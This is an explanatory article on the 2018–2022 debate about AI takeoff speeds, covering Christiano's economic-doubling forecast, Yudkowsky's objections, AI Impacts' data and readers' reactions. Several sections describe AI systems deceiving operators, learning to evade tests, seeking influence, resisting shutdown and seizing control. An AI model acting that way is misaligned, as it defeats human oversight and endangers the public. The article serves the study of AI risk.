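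One reader asked whether the reply also applied to differences between people, since John von Neumann, a great mathematician, had a brain of roughly ordinary size. Christiano said that it did, but less well, because evolution came closer to optimizing humans for technical ability than it did chimpanzees.

### Secret sauce and universality

Christiano used "secret sauce" to mean a single crucial insight on which general intelligence might depend, much like the one algorithm AI Impacts had considered. He argued that such insights were uncommon in the history of technology and that past AI applications had depended relatively little on them. He asked people who disagreed for their best historical examples.

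Yudkowsky answered with examples of sudden jumps, including the gap between chimpanzees and humans, nuclear fission, the Wright brothers, and the transformer, the design behind modern language models. He also cited two DeepMind programs. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, combined mostly known techniques and still broke the trend in Go. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, shocked researchers in that field even though they had seen the first AlphaFold. The later post *Foom & Doom 1* restates the idea for the era of large language models, arguing that there is an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence", that the human brain proves it exists, and that the AI built on it will arrive suddenly. A commenter on the post pointed out that many of Christiano's original arguments don't depend on language models, since somebody should be able to build a worse version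 of any new kind of AI first.

Christiano also calls a mind "universal" if it could keep learning on its own and become as capable as you like, given enough time. Humans seem to be universal, while chimpanzees do not. If AI is not yet universal, it has to become so at some point, and that change might start a fast takeoff.

Christiano thought this picture treated AI as a human with a handicap that gradually shrinks to nothing. If universality is extremely useful, designers will try to get it as early as possible, even if the system is slower or more expensive. The first universal AI would then be poor in other respects, and people would have time to improve it. He suspected that researchers could already have made a universal AI in 2018 if they had tried, and that they didn't because it would have been very slow and universality wasn't important to performance.

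Yudkowsky found it very plausible that AI would become universal while it was still quite crude, but he pointed out that this wouldn't give anybody four years. The first humans to think generally could not write programs, do precise arithmetic or copy themselves. The first universal AI might do all of these well from the start, because it would come from gradient descent, the training method that adjusts a network gradually to fit a huge collection of examples. Its owners could then give it a hundred times more computing power. Christiano's reply is a good answer to the view that universality must come late and suddenly, but it gives much less reason to think that a long time would pass between a weak universal system and a very strong one.

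### The price of a slightly worse model

AI Impacts had answered the train versus test argument by saying that the many copies of a newly trained system would replace software that was only somewhat worse. Christiano gave an argument about money for why the somewhat worse software would exist:

- Suppose somebody can raise $X to train an AGI that could take over the world.
- Then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising $X/2 to train one that could "merely radically transform the world", because the investors would get six months of absurd profits.
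- The same goes for military power. If an AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a rival could have spent less, earlier, to gain a large but smaller advantage, and used it to take the owner's things.

If $X is $10 billion, somebody should have spent $5 billion six months before. Repeating the argument for each earlier six months gives $625 million two years before the $10 billion is spent, and about $39 million four years before. Each step requires the cheaper system to be nearly as valuable relative to its cost as the next one. That is plausible for one step but much less obvious for eight, though a four-year doubling does not require the system at the start to be anywhere near as powerful as the one at the end.

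The argument also depends on investors knowing what they would get for their money. Yudkowsky thought this was the essay's main hidden assumption. Borrowing a term from the investor Peter Thiel, he said it required a world without "secrets", meaning things that somebody could find out but few people yet believe. In such a world, everyone can see which line of research leads to AGI, and somebody has already funded every profitable step along it. He didn't consider that impossible, and gave computer chips as an example of an industry where many small, expensive improvements add up to steady progress. But he said most big moments in technology had looked different. The Wright brothers' work was a tiny part of all spending on transport, and the first nuclear reactor was a small part of all spending on military research. Likewise, even with a trillion dollars invested in AI, somebody could spend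 $1 billion on the approach that works before anyone else has spent $100 million on it.

His second objection was that an AGI strong enough to transform the world radically might already be too dangerous for its owners to use. They would then hold it back, and nobody would collect six months of profits. Christiano's financial argument works best if developers can make each system do roughly what they want as soon as they have trained it.

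### Self-improvement and the chain reaction

Christiano applied the same pattern to AI that develops better AI. He expected AI that helps a little with AI research to come first, then AI that is mediocre at improving itself, and then AI that excels at it. Each stage would speed up research more than the last, so growth would accelerate, possibly to extreme speeds, without a sudden jump.

Yudkowsky replied with an example from nuclear physics. In a nuclear pile, neutrons split atoms, which releases the next generation of neutrons. The multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. If it is 0.999, then after 10,000 generations the number of neutrons has fallen to 0.999^10,000, or about 0.00005, times its starting value. If it is 1.001, the number has grown to 1.001^10,000, or about 22,000, times its starting value. The two piles have almost the same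 design, but their final neutron counts differ by a factor of nearly 500 million.

This is a counterexample to the idea that a small change in design always means a small change in outcome. How well it fits AI depends on the number of generations. After 20 generations, the two piles are at 98% and 102% of their starting levels, which are hard to tell apart. The small difference matters only after thousands of generations in which nobody rebuilds the pile. If one round of AI improving AI takes a week, 10,000 rounds take about 190 years, and people will have changed the system many times by then. But Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that could read its own code, copy itself and test changes on the copies. Astral Codex Ten recounts that he had once asked what progress would look like with minds running a million times as fast as ours. At that speed, a week's thinking takes about 0.6 seconds, and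 10,000 rounds take less than two hours if the work doesn't have to wait for experiments or new hardware.

Christiano answered that people are already improving AI, so the process never has to pass from dying out to growing. He asked Yudkowsky to consider how much AI adds to the speed at which the whole research community improves AI. At some point AI doubles that speed. It may double it again six months later, and again three months after that. On this view, AI overtakes human researchers when it improves AI about as fast as they do. Christiano asked why anyone would expect this to happen only once AI could double its abilities in ten seconds. If a system could go from ordinary to overwhelming in a day, a system built years earlier should have been able to do it in a month, and would have done it first.

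Astral Codex Ten found Christiano's picture more natural. It argued that an AI has no equivalent of neutron loss, so any AI that reliably improves itself at all is in some sense above the critical threshold. The important question is whether each improvement makes the next one easier to find, because the AI is smarter, or harder, because the easy improvements are gone. The article also imagined research as a mixture of human and machine labor. A breakthrough would come to need only a thousandth of an hour of human work before it needed none, so removing the last of the human work would make little difference. Yudkowsky could reply that any machine able to do two-thirds of the work of groundbreaking research could do all of it, but the article noted that in some laboratories interns do much of the work and still need a brilliant professor for the rest.

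Christiano's smooth version is still extremely fast. He mentioned doubling times that fall from 12 months to 6 and then 3. If that pattern continued, the infinite series of doublings would finish within two years, so a four-year doubling of world output would have to be well under way before the series began. The prediction about world output is therefore stronger than the claim that self-improvement is gradual, and someone could accept gradual self-improvement but reject the prediction. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano's "before" was meant to suggest five years, when the argument fitted five days equally well.

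### Whether 95% of the design gives 10% of the effect

Yudkowsky objected more generally that Christiano kept inferring gradual progress in effects from gradual progress in design. He granted that any powerful AI would have precursors, but argued that a system with 95% of the final design need not have 95% of its impact, or even 10%. No earlier company with 95% of the ideas behind Amazon now has 10% of its stock-market value. No cryptocurrency launched a year before Bitcoin had 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but have not flown a tenth of the way to the Moon. An hour before the first nuclear pile in Chicago became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining but produced no useful power.

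He argued that an "incremental effect" doesn't follow from an "incremental precursor", and gave some examples of how the connection could break. The final system might have one extra insight that lets it apply its abilities much more widely. The world might also have thresholds of its own. If people already need only a day to design a vaccine, an AI that could do it in an hour would change very little, because the time goes into testing and approval. An AI might hide its abilities until it could do so perfectly. One version might also start a feedback loop that the version before it could not sustain.

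Yudkowsky had a point about the logic, and Christiano needed independent support for his second premise. But Christiano pointed out in the chat that Yudkowsky's examples have a weakness, because progress is gradual only if somebody is trying. AlphaGo jumped ahead because a large laboratory entered a field where individual programmers had written most of the leading programs. Christiano thought the jump was equal to a few years of progress. He said that AI research near AGI would look nothing like that, because a newcomer would have to compete with an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars. He expected this kind of surprise to be common for individual projects and rare for the best systems in the world. He admitted that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if spending went from $100 billion over all of history to $1 trillion in a single year.

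Christiano also wanted to see examples of sudden jumps from before any AI catastrophe. If powerful prototypes can appear suddenly, he argued, so should products worth $100 billion a year. He was surprised when research produced something worth vastly more than it cost. He predicted that the AI programming assistants then just appearing, such as OpenAI's Codex, would be poor at first, then slightly better, and would speed up programming a great deal before any takeoff. Codex might quickly reach revenue of less than $10 million a year and then double it every year. Yudkowsky said that he wouldn't be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or leapt ahead within two.

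The disagreement was hard to settle because Yudkowsky's view allowed for nearly any amount of ordinary progress before the decisive system, which he said might be the first to find what he called the "core of generality". Christiano replied that someone with that view could not claim credit for predicting events. The clearest test they found was a year in which the world economy grew by 10%. Christiano thought this was very likely to happen before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said that if AI were clearly the reason, he would feel relatively good about agreeing that it was the beginning of Christiano's prophecy.

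Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about who had the burden of proof. Christiano thought that each argument for a fast takeoff was fully compatible with smooth acceleration, so having many of them did not strengthen the case. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine a mirror-image essay that assumed a fast takeoff and explained why each argument for a slow one might fail. Astral Codex Ten sided with Christiano on this point, arguing that someone who has walked a thousand miles along a gentle slope and met three cliffs still needs particular evidence to expect the largest cliff yet just out of sight. This rule is reasonable if AI research resembles past progress, but Yudkowsky argued that general intelligence is different in kind and that humans are the only example of it.

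### Whether output has ever broken the pattern

In AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), Kokotajlo and his colleagues tested whether world output had always met this criterion. They used estimates from Wikipedia, most of which come from the economist J. Bradford DeLong. For each date, they calculated how long output had taken to double and checked whether an earlier doubling had taken no more than four times as long.

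AI Impacts found two apparent exceptions. World output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 BC and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 BC and 4000 BC, with no record of an earlier doubling in 24,000 years or less. Records from before 10,000 BC are sparse, so AI Impacts made a rough calculation. Late in that period, output took 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion, a third of the $1.8 billion needed to double. At that rate, doubling would have taken 45,000 years, or longer if growth had previously been even slower.

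A third case came close to breaking the rule. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. The rule still held because output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Output had also fallen between 1100 and 1300, so the doubling after 1300 looks more like a recovery than a takeoff.

The two exceptions are next to each other in time and follow the beginning of farming, around 9000 BC, so they may well be a single transition that the data split in two. The Industrial Revolution fit the pattern. Christiano's rule therefore held for only one of the two great changes in growth that Hanson had compared with AI and that fall within the period with usable records. That is a much weaker record than Christiano claimed for technologies in general. But the early figures deserve little trust, because they rest on estimates of population and on the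 assumption that output per person hardly changed.

Christiano had believed that nothing in history had crossed his threshold. When somebody pointed him to this check, he said he thought he had been wrong. He was somewhat skeptical of the numbers and expected later revisions to make the accelerations less sharp. He now described a fast takeoff as probably similar to the agricultural revolution, sped up 10,000 times.

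### How confident Christiano was

In the essay, Christiano gave a fast takeoff, by the doubling criterion, a probability of about 30%, and he later said he was still somewhere near that figure. Astral Codex Ten, which reports it as about one in three, noted that he was the leading gradualist only relative to the people he was arguing with. He gave a probability of 10–20% to the more extreme world that Yudkowsky imagined. The remaining 70% included slow takeoff, but also some probability that AI never causes explosive economic growth, and some that a single power stops growth before the four-year doubling happens.

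Other forecasters were further apart. When Astral Codex Ten described the debate, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Christiano's criterion a 69% chance of coming true, down about four points from before the two men's exchange. Kokotajlo put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 70% in the intuitive sense and about 85% measured by world output. One reason for the difference was that several things have to go right for output to double over four years. Rob Bensinger listed them in a summary of Yudkowsky's view. Researchers have to build AI good enough to transform the economy, that AI must not lead to superintelligence within four years, and companies and regulators have to let it spread widely in that time.

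Kokotajlo also argued that a slow takeoff is hard to reconcile with a short wait for AGI. If AGI were less than ten years away, the industry would hardly have time to mature, and output would hardly have time to double over four years first. Christiano agreed that if AGI were that close, the world would look very different from the one in his essay. In that case, his median estimate for the length of takeoff was more like a year, and he thought it very likely to last at least two months. AI would not have enough time to have big, broad effects beforehand.

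## What the 2018 texts said about many actors, weaker AI and warning

Christiano and AI Impacts explained at length why they expected gradual progress (covered in "The AI Impacts survey of technological jumps, as it stood in February 2018" and "Christiano's case that world output would double gradually before it doubled rapidly"). They wrote much less about who would have powerful AI, how widely people would be using weaker systems by then, and whether anyone would see trouble coming. Some of what they wrote on these subjects was part of a definition, some was a premise, and some was a passing remark.

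### Who has the powerful AI

The first sentence of *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano 2018) describes a fast takeoff as a breakthrough within a small group, and a slow one as a continuous acceleration spread across the broader economy "or a large firm". Each term combined a claim about speed with a claim about how many people are involved. Christiano's precise version of the forecast used world output, which doesn't measure who produces it.

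The words "or a large firm" allow a slow takeoff to happen inside one company. Suppose a firm that produces 1% of world output grows until total output has doubled, while everybody else produces the same as before. The firm now produces just over half of world output. If the growth took four years and no one-year doubling came first, this would be a slow takeoff by Christiano's test.

Christiano described a fast scenario in which whoever builds AGI has a decisive strategic advantage. It doesn't follow that nobody has one in the slow scenario. He came closest to arguing that nobody would when he wrote that a rival could spend less money earlier, gain a smaller military advantage, and use it to take the AGI owner's things. This requires a rival that can raise the money and knows what to build. The rest of his argument works equally well with one lab. He wrote that before an incredibly intelligent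 AI "we will probably have a slightly worse AI", which would be true even if a single lab built every system in the series.

In a short summary he posted with a link to the essay, Christiano also considered an AI counterpart to the chimpanzee, optimized for usefulness. He thought it would almost certainly give a decisive strategic advantage to anyone who introduced it to the world of 2018. Presumably it would not do so when it actually arrived, because other people would have systems nearly as good. A lab's power depends on what everyone else has, so gradual progress prevents a single winner only if several competitors share in it.

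Christiano knew that speed and concentration were different questions. In the comments on the summary, he noted that a debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky at the trading firm Jane Street had been about concentration rather than speed. One reader proposed asking separately how large a lead a team needs for a decisive strategic advantage, and how much time people have to solve the hard problems of alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend). Both can be measured in calendar time or in doublings of the economy. The reader imagined Alice, who expects growth to accelerate, centralized projects to have an edge, and AI to be fairly easy to control. Like people who believe in a fast takeoff, Alice expects the first mover to win, but she also expects the economy to double several times before anyone needs to have solved alignment.

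Christiano agreed that these questions should be separate. He added that the question about time is really several questions, each about how long people have between some event and the deadline for some task. Another reader took for granted that a sufficiently slow takeoff would produce several competing superintelligences, some of them unaligned. Christiano agreed with that reader that neither kind of takeoff was strictly easier to survive, but did not comment on the assumption that there would be several superintelligences.

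On the 2018 page, AI Impacts listed three things that a discontinuity makes more likely: one party gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a single important "deployment" event, and other very sudden and surprising events. It said that the first two "arguably" require a large discontinuity, and that the importance of planning for them therefore depends on how likely a discontinuity is. It did not give the argument. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the page's account of an intelligence explosion as a series of small steps. If such an explosion happened inside one project, that project could pull far ahead of everyone else without producing a discontinuity.

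Even if AI Impacts is right, it has ruled out only the possibility of one actor overpowering all the others. Two companies could share the frontier, or one company could lead by a wide margin and still be unable to defeat the world's armies. The survey of past technologies also couldn't have shown how many competitors there would be, because it tracked the best performance anyone had achieved each year. A graph of the best chess ratings looks the same whether ten programs took turns holding the record or one program always held it.

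In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, the blog post that introduced her collection of arguments about sudden progress, Grace asked whether advanced AI would let "some small group of people or AI systems take over the world". She thought the arguments would help answer that question. But she also thought the world could be taken over "without a step change in anything", though this seemed less likely to her, and she left the arguments about it for another time.

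Her claim is much weaker than the one on the page. If a takeover requires a jump, evidence against jumps is equally good evidence against a takeover, but if a takeover is only less likely without a jump, the same evidence lowers its probability by an amount nobody had estimated. AI Impacts kept editing the page after February 2018, so its wording may be later than hers. Either way, no one at AI Impacts had yet published the argument connecting smooth progress to the number of actors.

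### Weaker AI as a premise

Christiano did claim that weaker AI would change the economy first, but he used the claim as a premise. It is the second step of his basic argument, and his forecast of a four-year doubling depends on it. Citing the forecast as evidence that weaker AI will spread first is therefore circular, because the forecast is only as good as the reasons for believing that weaker AI will be useful and that people will use it.

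Christiano thought that people who expected a fast takeoff believed some factor made weak AI radically less useful. One candidate he considered was that nobody would try to build AGI until late, which he didn't believe. Another was that AGI would be much faster to deploy than the AI before it. An ordinary AI product might take years to spread because companies have to reorganize around it, while an AGI could do the reorganizing itself. Christiano replied that a somewhat worse AGI would have a deployment time somewhere in between.

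That is reasonable to expect, but it doesn't settle whether the worse AGI has time to spread. Suppose ordinary AI takes ten years to reach most firms, the somewhat worse AGI takes one year, and the final AGI takes a month. If the final AGI arrives six months after the worse one, it reaches most firms first. If it arrives three years later, the worse one has already spread everywhere and changed the economy. Christiano's forecast depends on the longer gap, which gradual improvement in AI doesn't guarantee.

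AI Impacts relied on a similar premise in its reply to the argument about cheap copying, and did not discuss how long the earlier AI would have to spread. Grace did not discuss the economy in her post.

The economy can also change without many people using AI. The firm that grows from 1% of world output to half of it could keep its AI to itself and sell only steel, medicine and software. World output would double, but its customers would get no new AI. Conversely, AI can develop gradually and hardly affect the economy until it is about to transform it, as *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out. One early reader of Christiano's summary worried that measuring takeoff by output would draw people into disputes about economics when they should be discussing what AI could do.

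### What people would be alarmed about

Christiano predicted that the world would already be in turmoil by the time incredibly powerful AI arrived, and that "probably everyone" would be "freaking out". This comes right after his claim that weaker AI will already have transformed the world, and people would be alarmed about that transformation. They could worry about jobs, the stock market or a neighboring country's army even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. The prediction sounds more like one of early warning than anything else in his essay, but early warning in the stronger sense requires systems that fail or misbehave in ways that show people what more powerful systems might do.

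Elsewhere in the essay, Christiano came closer to this. He wrote that if takeoff is slow, people will clearly see that AI is about to transform the world long before humanity destroys itself, they will have some time to experiment with different approaches to safety, and policymakers will have time to understand AI and respond. The mention of experiments suggests that weaker systems would have problems similar to those of stronger ones, since otherwise people would learn little from experimenting on them. But the passage only describes the time people would have, without arguing that the problems would be similar or that people would learn from them.

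He immediately qualified the prediction by saying that the whole process would take only a few years and that people "could easily drop the ball unless we prepare in advance". One reader thought "slow" was a misleading word for such a scenario, and had been calling takeoffs of a few years fast because existing institutions would have little time to prepare and respond.

Christiano told a reader that the "singularity", the point at which change becomes too fast for people to follow, would come months rather than years after AI became better than people at everything. But he thought that if nobody had solved alignment, people would die before either happened. Any useful warning would therefore have to come from systems that were still worse than people at some things.

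AI Impacts did not discuss warning by name. It said that discontinuities make "very sudden and surprising events" more likely, which does not rule out surprises under smooth progress. It used the qualifier "arguably" only for two other effects, a decisive strategic advantage and a single deployment event.

### What each claim needs besides gradual progress

Each of the three claims needs at least one premise that neither Christiano nor AI Impacts established in 2018:

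1. For many labs to be near the frontier, the leader's advantage in time has to be short compared with the pace of progress.
2. For weaker AI to be in wide use first, there have to be few barriers between what a system can do and what people use it for.
3. For failures to give early warning, misbehavior has to become more visible as systems become more capable, and people have to respond to it.

The evidence on these claims is in the sections "Whether gradual progress keeps many labs near the frontier", "Whether weaker AI is in wide use first" and "Whether failures show in time to act".

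The same lead matters more when progress is faster, so the first premise concerns the pace of progress as well as the lead. If ability doubles every six months, a lab that is two months ahead has a system 2^(2/6), or about 1.26, times as capable as its rival's. If AI speeds up research until ability doubles every month, the same lead makes it 2^2, or four, times as capable. Kokotajlo made a historical version of this argument in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He judged that a great power could have taken over the world during the era that began with the Industrial Revolution if it had pulled ahead by 30 years more than any country did. If AI brings changes of the same kind 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months should be enough. Secrecy could make a lead last that long. One of the essay's first readers suggested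 that some group might get significantly ahead and stop its methods from leaking, and pointed out that it would have incentives to do so.

Barriers to use can come from the owner, the buyers or the state. In the transcript of his chat with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Yudkowsky expected the methods behind AGI to be good enough for self-driving cars. But he thought the cars would stay off the road unless the AI could also manipulate the officials who had to approve them, and he advised against teaching that skill to any AI that people were trying to keep under control. He was probably too pessimistic about regulation across the whole economy, since firms can use AI to write software or advertisements without needing approval. But a four-year doubling of world output would have to include heavily regulated sectors such as medicine, construction and transport.

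Yudkowsky's objections to early warning are stronger. He imagined an AI that could hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It would expect to be caught, so it would do nothing suspicious. An AI that could hide everything would act. The ability to hide would improve gradually between these two points, perhaps within two hours, but the AI's visible behavior would change all at once. An even weaker AI might understand its situation only partly and avoid some of the things its operators would consider bad, and Yudkowsky expected them to be pleased with it. On this account, AI would seem to become better behaved during the years when it was learning to deceive people.

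How convincing this is depends on whether AI systems learn to hide misbehavior before they misbehave in ways that people notice. An AI that is bad at deception should sometimes get caught, and many such AIs might exist before a good deceiver does. Yudkowsky's example works only if weak deceivers know they are weak, because those that overestimate themselves would give people the warning.

People also have to act on what they see. Christiano's remark about everyone "freaking out" reminded Yudkowsky of Covid, which came in waves that were fairly predictable locally. In September 2021, he complained that regulators were still working at a leisurely pace and that rich countries had stopped hurrying to build vaccine factories once they had their own doses. His evidence was selective, since governments had also closed large parts of their economies and paid for vaccines at record speed. His narrower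 point is that a frightened public doesn't necessarily demand the measures that specialists would choose. *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* similarly suggests that there might be no consensus that general AI matters until it exists, so people would dismiss the risks as "overblown" until it was too late. Rapid change might replace weak institutions with more competent ones, but it might also break them before better ones form.

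Having many actors can make it harder to respond to warning signs. Yudkowsky allowed that a lab might recognize the signs, back off and try to make its AI safe, but he expected the lab to fail and somebody else to go ahead anyway. If he is right, having many actors makes early warning less useful, because every additional lab near the frontier also has to heed it.

### A smooth path on which all three claims fail

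Suppose the best AI system's score on a measure of ability quadruples every year without jumps. A system that scores 1,024 could double world output if everyone used it, and a system with a lower score would add proportionally less. The leading lab is 18 months ahead of the next. Most firms use systems like the ones the leading lab had three years earlier, because the lab keeps its best work for its own research and because contracts, regulation and habit slow the firms down.

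| Years before the end | Leading lab | Next lab | Typical firm | AI's addition to world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.02% |
| 2 | 64 | 8 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 256 | 32 | 4 | 0.4% |
| 0 | 1,024 | 128 | 16 | 1.6% |

The leading lab stays at least a factor of eight ahead of the next. In the final year, AI adds about one percentage point to economic growth, which economists would notice but is far below the 19% a year needed to double the economy in four years. The systems in ordinary use make up facts and lose hotel bookings, and people treat these as normal software faults. Inside the leading lab, an early system lies about its work, and the developers train it until their tests find no more lies. Its successors learn what the tests detect. People catch fewer lies each year, and when the score reaches 1,024, the system takes control of the lab and then of everything else.

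By AI Impacts' method, the leading lab's scores contain no discontinuity. Even if the lab gave its final system to every firm overnight, the typical firm's system would jump by only three years of progress, and AI Impacts counted ten years as a moderate jump. Christiano could fairly say that this is not the world he predicted, because world output doesn't double over four years before it first doubles in one year, so the takeoff is fast by his test. The case is a counterexample to arguments that start from smooth technical progress alone. Christiano's whole forecast also includes large economic effects from weaker AI, but people who accept it still need separate reasons to expect many labs and visible failures.

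Christiano would probably object most to the lab's secrecy. A year before the end, the lab has a system that could add a quarter to world output, and it is not selling it. Investors who suspected this would offer enormous sums to the lab or its rivals, and it is hard to believe that nobody would suspect it for three years. But the secrecy lasts three years in the table only because ability quadruples every year. If progress instead accelerates smoothly until ability quadruples every month, the same scores appear with months in place of years. The leader then needs to be only six weeks ahead, and the typical firm only three months behind. A lab can easily keep a system to itself for three months, and most firms take longer than that to approve new software.

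## How readers turned the argument into a scenario, 2018 to 2022

The first readers of the 2018 texts argued mostly about the shape of AI progress and said little about how many labs there would be or whether failures would be visible. Over the next four years, people writing forum comments, reviews and blog posts came to use "slow takeoff" for a whole scenario with many actors and early warning, though several writers objected.

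### What the first readers made of it

Christiano linked to his essay in a short LessWrong post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*. One commenter said they had moved towards expecting a continuous takeoff, mainly because of the section on chimpanzees. They had previously seen slow takeoff as a view that "didn't really appreciate the true potential for capability gain". Another commenter, who already knew Christiano's basic view, had expected such a careful post to be more convincing, and moved towards fast takeoff because it wasn't. Christiano replied that people who know his views should move away from them half the time when they hear his arguments, because anyone who could predict that the arguments would persuade them should have been persuaded already.

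A commenter who posts as Raemon had usually taken "slow takeoff" to vaguely suggest that there was little to worry about, because "our usual institutions will be able to handle it". Christiano's description of a world in which everything was already going crazy removed that impression, and Raemon drew the two kinds of takeoff as curves. The diagram became one of the most popular contributions to the discussion. Another reader asked what the vertical axis measured, and thought that with no unit on that axis and no dates on the other, "the whole disagreement seems a bit vapid". The complaint was fair, because a curve with no units can stand for world output, the ability of the best system, or how strange the world feels, and these need not rise together.

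The reader who proposed splitting the question into parts had contrasted Alice, who expects an early mover to win in a fast-growing economy, with Bob, who expects growth to stay near normal until the first AI crosses a threshold many decades from now and rapidly spirals out of control. In the reader's scheme, Bob is "fast" about how small a lead is enough to win, and "slow" about how long people have to solve alignment. Most people would say that Bob believes in a fast takeoff, although he thinks there is more time than Alice does.

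The reader who had taken several competing superintelligences for granted thought a slow takeoff was in some ways worse than a fast one. In a fast takeoff, the reader argued, an aligned AI only has to stop an unaligned one from appearing, and its strongest opponents are humans. In a slow takeoff, it has to compete with unaligned systems already in use while staying safe. Christiano replied that some plans work only if takeoff is slow and others only if it is fast, and that plans made for either simple case might do badly in a messier real one.

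### "It's all one conversation"

Around December 2019 and January 2020, LessWrong users nominated the best posts of 2018, reviewed them and voted. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, nominated Christiano's post because it had moved him "quite strongly towards continuous takeoff (from a position of ignorance)". Another nominator called its arguments some of the most important conceptual progress in AI safety in recent years and wrote that they had changed many people's opinions. Two others gave much of the credit to Raemon's diagram.

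Users also nominated the post in which Grace introduced the AI Impacts page. One considered this basically the same nomination as that of Christiano's post, because "it's all one conversation". The two texts reached similar conclusions, but AI Impacts asked whether any single advance would rise far above its trend, while Christiano predicted how world output would grow. Shah's phrase, "continuous takeoff", suits the first question better. Somebody who remembered only that phrase would have missed the four-year doubling, the part of Christiano's forecast that people could check.

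The nominators praised the post for changing their picture of how AI would develop. They did not mention the number of labs or the chance of noticing failures in time. One reviewer judged the post sound, mainly because Christiano was charitable to his opponents, but thought his claims read more like opinions. The reviewer voted to leave it out of the list of best posts because it came "from the middle of a conversation" and would be hard to follow for anyone who had not read the older debate. These comments come from a small group who liked the post enough to write about it, so they are good evidence of how it changed their own views but not of what AI researchers in general believed.

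The lack of a rebuttal from people who expected a fast takeoff helped the gradualists. In 2019 somebody asked on LessWrong, in *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, why nobody had answered two "forceful and well-received take-downs" in the fourteen months since they appeared. The asker wrote that the longer this went on, the less weight they put on the fast-takeoff side being right. A reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, explained that its researchers had not had time to write a thorough response and were trying to spend as little time as possible on anything but their main research. Yudkowsky's detailed response came only in September 2021. The silence was weak evidence that the case was hard to answer, because the people best placed to answer it were busy.

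### A catastrophe inside a gradual takeoff

Christiano did not think a gradual takeoff would be safe. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) wrote that AI catastrophe would probably not resemble the stereotype, in which a powerful and malicious system surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone. The post, published on 17 March 2019, assumes fairly broad deployment of AI. He thought such deployment less likely the faster takeoff went, but he was "scared even if we have several years".

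In the first of his two scenarios, machine learning makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure, but not much better at reaching others. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep whatever works. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether he should vote for her. A police force that automates its work to reduce complaints and make people feel safe can prevent crimes, but it can also suppress complaints and hide its failures. For a while people notice such problems and correct the targets. Eventually the corrections become too complicated for human reasoning, and they too depend on trial and error against some measurable target.

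In this scenario, things can go badly even if nobody is hiding anything. Many people are getting richer, and well-informed observers disagree in good faith about whether the automated economy is worse than the lobbying and corruption that came before. A state that slows down falls behind its rivals. Christiano thought there might never be a time when most people agreed that things had gone wrong.

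The second scenario is more violent. Training may produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. These will score well, because behaving well in training is a good way to gain influence, and seeming nice remains the best strategy if people give more power to systems that seem nice. Some of these systems fail openly. An automated company might steal money and disappear, or a law enforcement system might start seizing resources to avoid being shut down. The rest stay useful until a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack makes society too fragile to recover, and then many fail together.

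Christiano, a leading gradualist, doubted that the early failures would be enough of a warning. Precautions might be expensive, and people might refuse to pay for them until they saw a clear "warning shot". But if people were good at fixing small failures, he wrote, "we may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all". In this scenario takeoff is gradual, weaker AI is in wide use, and many companies, states and AI systems compete with one another, but people still get too little warning. Writers on multi-agent risk developed the theme of competition among many actors between 2019 and 2021.

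The comments show that readers still easily mistook the gradual version for a mild one. The journalist Dylan Matthews described the first scenario in Vox as one of human irrelevance, not extinction. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, thought Christiano's wording misled people into expecting no robot armies, when AI systems would end up controlling the means of force. Christiano agreed that he had understated the end state. He also said that the period of gradual decline "could be pretty brief" to an onlooker. If people had built a Dyson sphere, a vast structure for collecting a star's energy, by 2050, he thought it unclear whether anyone would care what had happened in 2048 and 2049. He had written about those years because they were the last when people could still do something. He was also more hopeful than the post suggests, since his median expectation was that people would solve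 alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

Wei Dai, another commenter, described a way for many actors to become one without any jump in technology. AI-run companies might merge much more easily than human ones, because AIs can combine their goals and become copies of one another. Some countries would forbid such mergers, while others would allow them in order to compete. One country might then let a single AI run its whole economy, and that AI could eventually overpower everyone else. Christiano treated this as a factor that would make his own scenarios worse.

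### Writers who pulled the claims apart

Later in 2019, Matthew Barnett published *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* to correct mistakes he had seen people make about the gradualist view. He called a takeoff continuous if AI developed roughly as one would expect from past progress, with no single project leaping far ahead of any earlier one.

Continuous progress can be fast. Barnett's example was generative adversarial networks, which learn to make images by training two neural networks against each other. In 2014 they produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 they produced nearly photorealistic ones. Over those roughly four years, each paper improved a little on the previous one and used somewhat more computing power.

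Barnett also did not think that continuous progress would keep power evenly spread. Rifles improved a little every decade, yet countries that could afford to manufacture them still had a large strategic advantage over those that couldn't. He pointed readers to Kokotajlo, who made the same point about AI in his argument about lead times. Barnett's definition compares each project with the projects before it, so a lab that improves steadily on its own last system satisfies the definition even if its nearest rival is years behind.

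Barnett kept the early-warning claim, however. He considered an AI that behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is safe from correction. If one AI could suddenly leap far ahead of civilization, people would have to get its values right the first time. He argued that under continuous takeoff, they could deal with such systems as they appeared. Each AI would be only slightly better than earlier ones, including those used to monitor it, so a failure would look more like a bad product launch, such as that of Windows Vista, than like world domination.

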